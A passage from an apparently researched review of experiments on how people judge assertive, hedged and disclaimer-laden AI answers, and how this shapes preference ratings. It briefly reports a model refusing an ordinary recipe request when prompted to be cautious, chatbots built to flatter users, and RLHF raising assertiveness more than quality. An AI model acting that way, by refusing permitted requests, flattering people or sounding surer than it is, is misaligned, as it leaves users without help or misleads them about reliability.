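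The correlation is less informative than it looks, because the form given to raters labeled the assertiveness item "Persuasiveness" and asked how assertive and persuasive the answer was. One of the three tasks was to write a compelling product description, and a persuasive product description is almost by definition a good one. That overlap probably explains some of the correlation. The preambles allow a more direct comparison. Asking for assertiveness raised quality scores only slightly above baseline, while asking for caution produced the worst-rated answers.

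To examine whether training on human preferences makes models more assertive, Hosking and colleagues then plotted each model's average quality against its average assertiveness. At a given level of quality, Llama 2 tended to sound more assertive than the other models, and Command 52B sounded the least assertive. Llama 2's style also changed more in response to the preambles. Its answer with the assertive preamble expressed delight at the sloe gin question, while its answer with the cautious one expressed concern about encouraging illegal activity and gave no recipe.

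They suggest that the explanation is how the companies used human feedback. Meta trained Llama 2 with "on-policy" RLHF, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training and learns from the scores they receive. Cohere had instead fine-tuned Command directly on preference scores. On this account, RLHF may have raised the quality of Llama 2's answers but raised their assertiveness even more.

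The authors call this evidence preliminary because the training details of the two models are not directly comparable, and they recommend repeating the test with equivalent base models. This caution is warranted, since Llama 2 13B and Command 52B also differ in size and developer. Llama 2 ran with a standing instruction to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe, while Command used an internal Cohere template that was not disclosed. Both models had learned from human preferences in some form, so the comparison can't show how a model behaves without that training. Two of the three authors also worked at Cohere, whose model appeared humbler. That doesn't make the plot wrong, but it is another reason for someone else to repeat the test.

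The comparison does support the narrower point that raters were willing to give good scores to a relatively unassertive model. Raters who judged only quality gave Command 52B an average score of 3.72, against 3.52 for Llama 2, even though Command 52B sounded less assertive for its quality.

### Tests with tighter control

No direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. In a direct replication, raters would look for mistakes in matched assertive and cautious versions of the same factual answers, and independent experts would check those same answers. Several experiments partly resemble this design.

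*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) has the cleanest manipulation. Participants estimated the probability that a model's answer to a trivia or exam question was correct. The model was right 50% to 63% of the time, depending on the experiment. Each answer came in nine versions, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths. In the shortest versions, the whole reply was one sentence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" or the same sentence with "not sure", so only the stated confidence differed.

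Perceived accuracy rose with each step from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". The evidence for this was very strong in all three experiments, which had 179 participants in total. But the reported tests combine all the lengths, and in the longer versions the content also changed with the confidence level. For a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the brief confident explanation included the false claim that velocity is conserved in collisions, while the brief unsure one included the point that the carts may have different velocities before and after.

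People also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, although these did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare sentence, where guessing would give 50%. Hosking and colleagues' cautious answers were shorter, and crowdworkers in their first experiment reported more factual errors in short answers (and in very long ones). Brevity could therefore explain part of the crowd's distrust of cautious answers.

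Sensitivity to stated confidence can also be useful. When Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the trials in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In the largest test, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people replies to questions about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Replies were correct or incorrect and came with either no sign of reliability or one of several, including confident or unconfident language, confidence labels, percentages and sources. Confidence and source indicators had a small effect on first impressions of the chatbot, including perceived accuracy, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the reply was right. People were skeptical of medical replies whichever sign came with them. Because these results cover labels and percentages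 as well as wording, they don't show how large the effect of wording alone is. They suggest that tone matters most when raters don't know the answer and don't check it.

One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed beforehand said that if the AI was very confident, she assumed it had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. This is a plausible reason why a confident tone might discourage checking.

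In a smaller study, *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people judged 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Tone made little difference to their perceptions, while accuracy strongly predicted trust. This is weak evidence that tone has no effect, because participants tended to see the chatbot as confident even when its phrasing was tentative. The replies also differed in content, and everyone saw them in the same order.

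These experiments do not establish whether hedges lower perceived accuracy or boosters raise it. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, assertive answers moved people's beliefs 13.2 points toward the AI's position, more than hedged answers but less than plain ones. Boosters did not make plain statements more persuasive and may have made them less so, although the researchers compared each version only with the hedged one. The results suggest that hedging reduces an answer's influence on beliefs.

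How a sentence weakens a claim also seems to matter. *Generics in science communication* compared three ways of wording the same scientific conclusions, none of them from an AI. People read both past-tense and hedged conclusions as applying less widely than present-tense generalizations. Yet compared with the generalizations, they rated the hedged versions slightly less credible and the past-tense versions very slightly more credible. The small drop in credibility therefore came from expressing doubt, not from narrowing the claim.

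*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the error checklist. The researchers gave each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, with an AI's moral verdict on it and the reasoning behind the verdict. In most cases, they had planted a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail in the reasoning. They changed individual words to make the text hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). The versions differed in length by only about 1.5 tokens (word fragments) on average, so brevity can't explain the results.

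Participants said the reasoning contained a factual or logical error 50.4% of the time after hedged wording, 47.0% after neutral wording and 40.5% after confident wording. In the researchers' statistical model, confident wording lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system hardly changed.

Boosters accounted for most of the effect here, which seems to conflict with the findings of Wu and colleagues. This may be because one study measured belief in a claim and the other measured detection of faults in an argument. A simpler possible reason is that the neutral texts in Park and colleagues could contain words such as "likely" and "suggests", so changing neutral wording to confident wording could also have removed mild hedges.

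This is the best available evidence that assertive wording itself, with the content nearly fixed, makes people report fewer errors, but it concerns moral reasoning about pictures rather than factual answers. The three percentages are also ambiguous in the same way as the crowd's figures in Hosking and colleagues, because they appear to include reasoning with no planted flaw, which 15.5% of people flagged anyway. Those false alarms depended heavily on the verdict. When it matched the benchmark's label, 4% of people reported an error in sound reasoning, compared with 27% when it didn't.

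Confident wording might therefore reduce false alarms as well as correct detections. If it cut the odds of reporting an error by 39% in every case, reports of errors in flawless reasoning would fall from 15.5% to about 10%, and reports of invented details from 66% to about 55%. The gap between these rates would shrink from 51 points to about 45. People would mostly become less willing to report errors in general, and only modestly worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

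## Hedging: trust, reliance and the detection of errors

A lower rating for a hedged answer may come from prejudice or from good sense. Hedged answers may well be wrong more often, and a rater who can't check the facts should then trust them less. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time when it answers plainly and 60% of the time when it hedges. The warranted discount is

P(right | plain) − P(right | hedged) = 80% − 60% = 20 points.

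If hedged answers are right 20 percentage points less often than unhedged ones, a rater who considers them 20 points less likely to be right is discounting sensibly, while one who considers them 40 points less likely is overreacting. A rater who knows that a hedged answer is right but still marks it down for accuracy is prejudiced against the wording. All three give hedged answers lower ratings, so telling them apart requires knowing how often the hedged answers in an experiment were right and whether raters could check them.

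### Judging by the opening words

In a task about capital cities, Zhou and colleagues showed each of 25 Americans 106 replies from an imaginary AI called Marvin. Every reply broke off before naming the city, so people had almost nothing to check. They chose to rely on 89% of the replies that opened with a booster, 86% of those that opened plainly (as in "The answer is") and 10% of those that opened with a hedge.

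People evidently took answers without a hedge to be confident. Based on these figures, people would rely on an assistant that never mentions its doubts almost as much as on one that says it is certain.

The 10% figure mostly describes answers that openly admit ignorance. Of 25 people, only 1 relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's", but 16 relied on "I believe it's" and 17 on "It is likely it's". Making people choose between relying and not relying also magnifies small changes in belief. Someone who relies on any answer they think is more likely right than wrong would go from always relying to never relying if their estimate of the chance that an answer is right fell from 55% to 45%.

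It is reasonable for readers with no other information to trust hedged answers less than answers with boosters. When Zhou and colleagues had nine models from 2023 answer exam questions and express their confidence, 53% of the answers with boosters were right, compared with 32% of those with hedges.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used the same kind of task with people fluent in English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people per language pair. Each person saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. People relied on 66% of replies with strong boosters in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure is well below the 89% reported by Zhou and colleagues, so reliance on confident wording is not always near-total.

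The same people also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Sensible interpretation explains this more easily than a fixed dislike of hedges does. Hedging is routine in Japanese, so a hedge is a poor sign of real doubt. Of the confidence phrases that GPT-4o produced in Japanese, 59% were hedges, whereas at least 96% of its English ones were moderate or strong. However, people also relied more on boosters in Japanese, so they may simply have been more trusting of any Japanese reply that mentioned confidence.

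How much a hedge should matter also depends on the model, and ordinary users have no way of knowing how closely a model's wording tracks its accuracy. In English, GPT-4o was right about 89% of the time when it used a strong booster, against roughly 81% overall on the same set of exam questions. For the two Llama models that Rathi and colleagues tested, accuracy was about the same however confident the wording was, so a hedge was almost no reason to trust an answer less.

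### Learning what a hedge is worth

People can find out with practice. In three further experiments, each with 25 new participants, Zhou and colleagues turned the task into a 50-round game in which Marvin named a city and players learned after every round whether they had decided well. Players who relied on an answer gained a point if it was right and lost a point if it was wrong, so relying was the better choice whenever the answer had more than a 50% chance of being right.

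In the calibrated game, right answers came with boosters and wrong ones with hedges. Players caught on quickly. They relied on 94% of boosted answers and 7% of hedged ones in the early rounds, and on 99% and about 1% after 20 rounds. Over the whole game, 97% of their decisions were right. (The researchers dropped the worst-scoring 20% of participants as likely spammers, which flatters these figures.)

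In the overconfident game, Marvin gave five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds and was well calibrated after that. Players relied on 81% of the boosted answers in those early rounds, although only 66% were right. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but it seems reasonable under the scoring rule. At 66% accuracy, relying on a boosted answer gained 0.32 points on average, so a player who could judge only by the wording should have relied on all of them. If half of the first 20 answers were right, as in the game as a whole, following the wording every time would have produced 75% good decisions, close to the 76% that players achieved.

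Once Marvin was calibrated again, players in the overconfident game made good decisions only 86% of the time. In the underconfident game, where Marvin had hedged on five right answers in the early rounds, players did worse at first (66%) but then recovered to 98%. Confident errors therefore seem to do more lasting damage than needless hedges. Confident errors also led players to rely on hedged answers more often (9%, up from 3% in the comparison condition), although every hedged answer in the overconfident game was wrong.

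Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, ran a similar test with percentages instead of words. Their 200 participants watched colored dots for one second, saw which color an AI picked as more numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. The two colors were equally numerous, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. The AI was right half the time.

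| How the AI stated its confidence | Good judgments, trials 1–10 | Good judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People who saw inflated or deflated confidence percentages learned to correct for them. But many people struggled to unlearn the idea that a confident source is more likely to be right. In the reversed condition, 44% were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

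Raters who produce preference data seldom get such training. They may see answers from several models in a session, and they may not be told afterwards which answers were right. They probably decide how much less to trust a hedged answer based on what hedges mean in everyday life, which may not match what they mean when the model uses them.

### "I'm not sure, but" and "It's not clear, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges on complete answers. They had 404 people answer eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, and most of the participants had help from a fictional AI search engine. Its answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong. In two of the groups, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge in place of "Yes" or "No". One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's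 not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of each answer was unchanged, and everyone could open the linked sources or search the web.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
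| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased the share of correct answers. (Poelitz and colleagues mistakenly summarize this study as finding no gain in accuracy.) Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the study does not show that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones.

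The people without AI did at least as well as everyone else. They drew on their own web searches for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw the AI's answers without hedges.

Kim and colleagues added hedges to answers at random, so hedged answers were as likely to be right as unhedged ones and gave people no reason to trust them less. People's accuracy improved anyway, apparently because the hedges prompted some of them to check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged questions and 23% of the unhedged ones. Unlike blanket distrust, checking tends to confirm right answers and expose wrong ones.

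An exploratory analysis that separates right AI answers from wrong ones fits this account. First-person hedges raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, and lowered it only from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right. Impersonal hedges had larger effects in both directions, raising accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and lowering it from 94.8% to 83.1% when it was right.

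Whether such hedges help overall depends on how often the AI is right. If a hedge costs 3.0 points on right answers and gains 8.4 on wrong ones, hedging every answer breaks even when the AI's accuracy q satisfies

3.0q = 8.4(1 − q), or q ≈ 74%.

The same calculation gives about 57% for the impersonal hedges. These figures are rough because the estimates are noisy, but they show why a study in which half the answers are wrong favors hedges. Adding hedges at random to the answers of a system that is right 95% of the time would probably do more harm than good.

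### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Psychologists have studied the same question with human advisers for much longer. People tend to treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a shortcut known as the confidence heuristic. It works well enough when knowledgeable people are more confident, but badly when anyone can sound certain without penalty.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) challenges the common inference that people want certainty and will punish an adviser who doesn't provide it. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports match, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones. But they did not penalise advisers for giving a range of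 outcomes or a numerical probability, or for calling one result "more likely" than another. When they had to choose, most preferred the adviser whose advice included the uncertainty.

An adviser can be confident about an uncertain prediction. "The home team has a 60% chance of winning" states a probability firmly, whereas "I'm not sure, but I think the home team will win" draws attention to what the speaker doesn't know.

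Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception. People did not like it when advisers who seemed confident qualified their advice with "probably". Benton and van Elswyk pointed out that this word can modify either the claim or the speaker's commitment to it, so listeners may have taken it as a loss of confidence rather than as part of the forecast.

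Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later put a range around numerical estimates. In all but one of the studies that tested this, people were at least slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

These results concern events that had not yet happened, so nobody could know the answer. Alquist, in *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, calls this objective uncertainty, as opposed to subjective uncertainty, which is not knowing facts that already exist. Alquist suggests that subjective uncertainty is more unpleasant, since the failure to know is the person's own. The distinction is just as useful for judging advisers. "There's a 60% chance of rain on Saturday" may be the best possible answer, but "There's a 60% chance that the capital of Palau is Ngerulmud" shows that the speaker hasn't looked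 it up.

The main AI experiments on hedging all used questions with settled answers: capital cities, medical facts, exam questions and puzzle pieces. A hedge here nearly always suggests a gap in the AI's knowledge, so from Gaertig and Simmons's work on human advisers we would expect people to mark the AI down for it. The experiments don't show that people would also mark down an AI for giving odds on an election or a range for next year's house prices.

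The comparison of two kinds of hedge in Kim and colleagues comes closest to a test. The first-person "I'm not sure" is about the speaker, while the impersonal "It's not clear" could be about the evidence. Participants read them somewhat differently. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group was more likely to mention conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question (51.5%, against 41.3%).

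The two groups also differed in their willingness to use the system. First-person hedges made people less willing, with a score of 2.91 compared with 3.25 for unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges did not (3.36), and the difference between the two kinds of hedge was statistically significant. People who saw impersonal hedges still agreed with fewer of the hedged answers (70.9%) than of the unhedged ones (84.7%). They were more cautious about those particular answers without becoming less willing to use the system, much as Gaertig and Simmons's work would suggest.

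The match is incomplete. If first-person hedges had made the AI seem incompetent, people should have rated it as less trustworthy, but their beliefs about its trustworthiness were almost the same in all three groups (3.90 without hedges, 3.86 with first-person hedges and 4.00 with impersonal ones). Their willingness to use the AI did fall. They may have been annoyed by a tool that keeps apologizing, which is closer to disliking the wording than to judging the AI inaccurate.

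Personal wording may also weaken claims of certainty. A 2024 paper in *Cognition* is titled *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"*, which is also its finding. This result is evidence against Kim and colleagues' worry that first-person expressions of confidence would make overreliance worse. Perhaps "I" reminds listeners that they are hearing one speaker's opinion, whether or not the speaker is sure.

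### How large a discount is warranted

In the nine-version test by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted answers more when they sounded surer or came with a longer explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, against 9 for a bare statement of confidence). Length was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Relying on the wording was helpful when the hedges matched the model's knowledge, but nearly useless when they did not.

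The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78% on a measure of telling right answers from wrong ones, where guessing scores 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%, so most of the information about reliability in those probabilities did not reach them.

In the trials where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people scored 65% to 69%. Their estimates also came closer to the models' real accuracy, and for GPT-3.5 the average gap shrank from 26 points to 15. The researchers chose the cutoffs for low and high probability using the same data, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller with new questions. For GPT-3.5, the average score across all the cutoffs they tried was still 65%, compared with 59% for ordinary explanations.

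A smaller experiment with 81 people controlled the content of the explanations better. Two models rewrote their original explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. For a question about colliding carts, all three rewrites kept the same physics. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, people scored 68% for one model and 69% for the other, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on changes in the reasoning.

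Spotting a doubtful answer did not help people replace it with a better one. When participants overruled the AI on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. They had no easy way to find the correct answer. Kim and colleagues' participants could follow links and search the web, which may be why hedges improved their final answers.

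In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, people rated how likely the AI was to have picked the right piece and said whether they would accept its move.

| What people saw | Perceived correctness (0–100) | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 77.6 | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 67.3 | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| Same description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 56.1 | 36.4% | 73.7% |
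| Same description, with hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high | 61.5 | 50.2% | 60.1% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 53.7 | 30.1% | 64.8% |

Perceived correctness fell from 77.6 with the original messages to 56.1 with the messages that had well-placed hedges, and acceptance of wrong moves fell from 78.3% to 36.4%. But the hedged messages also precisely described the piece. If the partner had asked for a pink spiral and the AI described a blue one, people could see the mistake without any hedge. The description alone accounts for about half of each drop.

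The fair comparison is between the described messages with and without hedges. The hedges lowered perceived correctness by 11 points and acceptance of wrong moves by 21, though the second drop was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Acceptance of right moves fell by 5 points, which could easily be chance. This is an excellent tradeoff, but no real assistant could place its hedges only on wrong moves.

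The hedges that followed the AI's own uncertainty are more realistic, and they allow a comparison between how much people lowered their ratings and how much they should have. Of the hedged choices, 31% were right, compared with 36% of all choices, so a hedge should have lowered a person's estimate of the chance that a choice was right by about 5 points. Ratings of those choices fell by about 14 points on average, from roughly 68 without the hedge to 54 with it.

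By that standard people overreacted, but they got no feedback and could not have known how weak a signal these hedges were. The overreaction also brought their average estimate closer to the truth, because they had been far too trusting to begin with. Even the lowered estimate of 54 was well above the true figure of 31. The harm was that acceptance fell more for hedged moves that were right (from 87% to 49%) than for hedged moves that were wrong (from 57% to 41%).

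Most of this evidence suggests that people treat hedges as information, sometimes giving them too much weight, rather than simply disliking them. Participants adjusted when feedback showed that stated confidence was too high or too low, and in Warren and colleagues' large experiment the effect of confidence signals disappeared once people learned whether the reply was right. But the AI experiments mostly measured what people said they believed or would do, and a preference rating covers more than that. A rater who has checked a hedged answer and found it correct might still choose the plain version because it is more pleasant to read. People were less willing to use an AI that kept saying "I'm not sure", which suggests that some raters would make that choice.

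## Warnings and disclaimers: does caution look like safety?

Suppose the label on a painkiller allows up to 8 tablets a day, and an assistant tells someone to take 12. Another version of the answer contains the same advice to take 12 but adds, "Consult a doctor before taking this." Raters might consider the second version safer even if the warning doesn't protect anyone.

A warning could change a reader's opinion in at least three ways. The reader might trust the figure less, trust the assistant more because it seems candid about its limits, or judge the answer less harmful while still believing it. These effects can work against each other. For example, a reader who finds the assistant candid might conclude that it is probably right about the 12 tablets. Only the third effect is a change in perceived safety, and researchers have studied it the least.

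### Disclaimers before a text

In *Always Check Important Information!*, Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025) measured trust in a text separately from trust in its author. Their three experiments also appear in Henestrosa's dissertation, *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (2025). Before reading a science article, most participants read a short introduction to AI. It gave either a basic definition alone or a definition followed by AI's strengths, its limitations, or both. The researchers then told them that an AI had written the article, alone or with a person.

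In 2021, 341 German speakers read two passages about climate change. They rated the text about equally credible whether they had read about the AI's strengths or its limitations. Style mattered far more. A neutral version scored almost a full point higher on a 7-point scale than one that gave the same facts but added words such as "terrifying" and "shocking", so the scale could detect a sizeable effect.

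In 2022, 409 Americans read an article about fat-shaming, and again the disclaimers made no reliable difference to how credible they found the text. When the AI was the only author, however, reading about its limitations lowered its credibility as an author from 6.32 to 5.51. Author credibility did not change significantly when a human had checked and revised the article. The size of the drop for the AI alone is doubtful, because the published spread of ratings is almost the widest possible on a 7-point scale with that average. This suggests a mistake in the table or in the description of the scale.

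In 2024, 512 German speakers read an article by GPT-4 about social media and mental health, some with a disclaimer about the AI. No disclaimer changed the credibility of the text. A disclaimer about the AI's limitations raised the author's credibility by about a third of a point, compared with a basic definition or no disclaimer, and one about its strengths raised it by about as much. A disclaimer covering both raised it by less than a tenth of a point, although the differences among these three groups may be noise. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle suggest that any extra information about an unfamiliar technology may make it seem more credible. Candour is a poor explanation for the increase, since the disclaimer about strengths had a similar effect to the one about limitations.

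The researchers kept only people who could recall what their disclaimer had covered, which removed 284 of 657 people in the 2021 experiment and 154 of the remaining 665 in the 2024 one. The null results for the text therefore come from readers who had noticed the disclaimer, and ordinary users probably pay less attention. The filter also makes the rise in the author's credibility harder to interpret, because people who saw no disclaimer didn't have to pass a recall test. But people who read the basic definition did, and they gave much the same ratings as people who read nothing, so the filter probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

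### Warnings around an unchanged answer

In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering two everyday questions, one about poor sleep. For half the participants, each answer was followed by a row of labels, such as "authoritative source A", and a short panel. The panel warned that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for them, and recommended that they check authoritative sources and consult a professional where appropriate.

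On 7-point scales, people who saw the additions were more inclined to check the information (4.72, against 4.41) and found the chatbot slightly less trustworthy (5.20, against 5.39). Their willingness to rely on the answer was not significantly lower (4.97, against 5.03). The source labels may have raised trust while the panel lowered it, and the experiment could not separate the two effects.

Yu and colleagues also report improved "trust calibration", but their index is only people's intention to rely minus their intention to check, with both put on a common scale. Good calibration would mean trusting right answers more than wrong ones, and the experiment did not vary whether the answers were right.

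In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 500 American adults saw the same five health conversations with a chatbot. The comparison group saw only the familiar line "AI can make mistakes" below the chat. Everyone else first worked through a set of cards, each describing a risk of AI with an example of a bad answer, and said how important each risk was.

Trust in AI for health information averaged 2.73 out of 5 after the cards, compared with 3.13 without them (d = −0.45, just under half a standard deviation). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. But people were no surer about when to rely on AI (3.85 out of 5 with the cards, 3.97 without). That is not necessarily a failure, because people who overestimate their own judgment should become less sure of it. In an exploratory analysis, the cards were associated with higher confidence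 among people who knew more about AI, and with lower confidence among people who like analytical thinking less.

In both experiments, the researchers kept the answers identical across conditions and varied the interface or what people read beforehand. This gives tighter control than rewriting the answers can, but the results don't show how people react when the warning is part of the assistant's own reply.

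*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng et al., 2026) tested whether a warning that changes people's opinion of a chatbot also makes them less open to its influence. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no banner above the chat, and the rest saw one of three. The first stated only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

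The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The two fuller banners lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but neither clearly changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends.

The contrast is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because all of these effects are small. With the most detailed banner, people's belief that they were in the right fell by an estimated 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02). That interval includes effects as large as the drop in trust. The evidence on making amends is firmer, because the interval for the same banner excludes an improvement of more than about 0.09.

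### Candour as a reason for trust

Some people take a warning as a good sign. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (2021), Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary had 32 people each ask four simulated voice assistants questions about medication. All four gave advice that clinicians had judged harmful in the circumstances, such as recommending aspirin and similar painkillers to someone on a blood thinner. Two then added that the information was not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor.

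In interviews afterwards, one participant approved of the disclaimer because "real companies always have a disclaimer", while another found the advice more credible without one. Others dismissed the disclaimer as legal cover or as stating the obvious. When asked which assistant they would rather consult again about medication, 17 people chose one that had used the disclaimer and 15 chose one that hadn't. Preference data from these 32 choices would contain almost no sign that people liked or disliked the warning.

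*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) quotes a participant who felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. It is hard to tell how common this reaction is from the ratings of the study's 52 participants. When asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them, they gave an average of 3.12 out of 5 for texts with no disclaimer, and between 3.23 and 3.40 for texts with one.

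The larger experiments suggest that warnings make an AI seem less honest, if anything. The fuller banners in Ibrahim and colleagues lowered moral trust as well as trust in the chatbot's performance. The cards in Zhou, Tu and colleagues lowered scores on a set of questions that included whether AI assistants are honest. But these warnings were statements about the AI rather than by it, so readers had no reason to credit a chatbot with candour when a banner warned that it might flatter people. To test the effect of candour, researchers would need to compare the same warning in the assistant's reply and in a notice from the company that runs it.

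### Nobody has asked about harm

The table shows what each of the main studies measured.

| Study | Trust in the answer | Trust in the AI or author | Harmfulness of the answer | What people would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle | No reliable effect | Lower in one experiment, higher in another | Not measured | Read such texts again: no reported effect |
| Yu and colleagues | Not measured separately | Slightly lower | Not measured | Check more, rely about as much |
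| Zhou, Tu and colleagues | Not measured | Lower | Not measured | No surer when to rely on AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Lower perceived quality with the most detailed banner | Slightly lower | Not measured | No clear change in making amends |
| Bickmore and colleagues | Mixed comments in interviews | Mixed comments in interviews | Not measured | Contact a professional more often |

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which people rate the harmfulness or safety of the same AI answer with and without a warning. The nearest thing to a question about harm is an item on the risk of being misled, one of four in Yu and colleagues' trustworthiness score. There is therefore very little direct human evidence that cautious framing makes answers seem safer. The idea is plausible, but it is mostly extrapolated from studies of trust.

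Researchers could ask this question about the two painkiller answers without much difficulty, using a form much like the one described in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024). On that form, people rate a prompt and the resulting image on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "completely" harmful. They rate harm as they personally see it separately from harm in general, and they can answer "unsure".

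The scores would be harder to interpret. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, point out that many safety datasets contain both a request and a reply but record only one label. Raters may judge the whole exchange even when told to judge only the reply. A warning could then improve the label by making the exchange look responsible, even if the rater thinks the advice is just as dangerous.

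Oesterling and colleagues also built simple models to predict individual annotators' safety labels. These models treat a text as safe unless something in it counts as evidence of harm, and nothing can count in its favour. That is a reasonable way to describe most safety rules, but the models therefore can't show whether a reassuring sentence offsets a dangerous one for a rater.

Lay raters may also fail to notice harm. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, three physicians reviewed each of 100 ChatGPT answers, and 16 answers were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one of the three. Patients rated those answers as useful and empathetic as the rest, while physicians rated them much lower for usefulness and correctness. The physicians rarely agreed on which answers were harmful, and two of them flagged the same answer only once. The patients did not rate harm directly, but a rater who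 can't recognize a dangerous answer has little besides its tone and warnings to judge it by.

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that nine of 11 older language models used as safety judges tended to favour an answer as safer when an apology was added at the start. This does not show that people do the same.

### When a warning makes the wrong dose less dangerous

For the painkiller answer, actual safety depends on what readers do:

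expected harm = P(a reader takes 12 tablets) × average harm from taking them.

The warning doesn't change the effect of 12 tablets on the body, so it can reduce the expected harm only if fewer people take them. Suppose that without a warning, 40 of every 100 readers would take the tablets, 50 would look up the dose and 10 would ask a doctor. Also suppose that everyone who looks it up or asks discovers the mistake. The table compares this with four invented outcomes with the warning.

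| | Take 12 tablets | Look up the dose | Ask a doctor | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 40 | 50 | 10 | – |
| Some who would have taken the tablets ask a doctor | 25 | 50 | 25 | 37.5% lower |
| Some who would have looked it up ask a doctor | 40 | 35 | 25 | Unchanged |
| Nobody acts on the warning | 40 | 50 | 10 | Unchanged |
| The warning reassures some readers | 45 | 45 | 10 | 12.5% higher |

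If the warning leads some people who would have taken the tablets to see a doctor instead, a rater who scores that version as safer is right, although the answer is still dangerous for the 25 who take them. If nobody acts on the warning, the higher score reflects only an impression. The result is easiest to misread when people ask a doctor instead of looking up the dose. Just as many would take the overdose as without the warning, but a survey would find 15 more people planning to consult a doctor, which sounds like a success.

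The results from Bickmore and colleagues have this ambiguity. After hearing harmful advice, people said they would contact a health professional in 19 of 64 trials with the disclaimer and 4 of 64 without it. This is the best evidence that people would act on a warning attached to a dangerous answer, although it comes from a small study of what people said they would do. But Bickmore and colleagues report no effect of the disclaimer on how often people said they would simply follow the advice, which happened in 54 of the 128 trials. In some of the 15 extra trials where people chose to contact a professional, they might otherwise have looked for more information.

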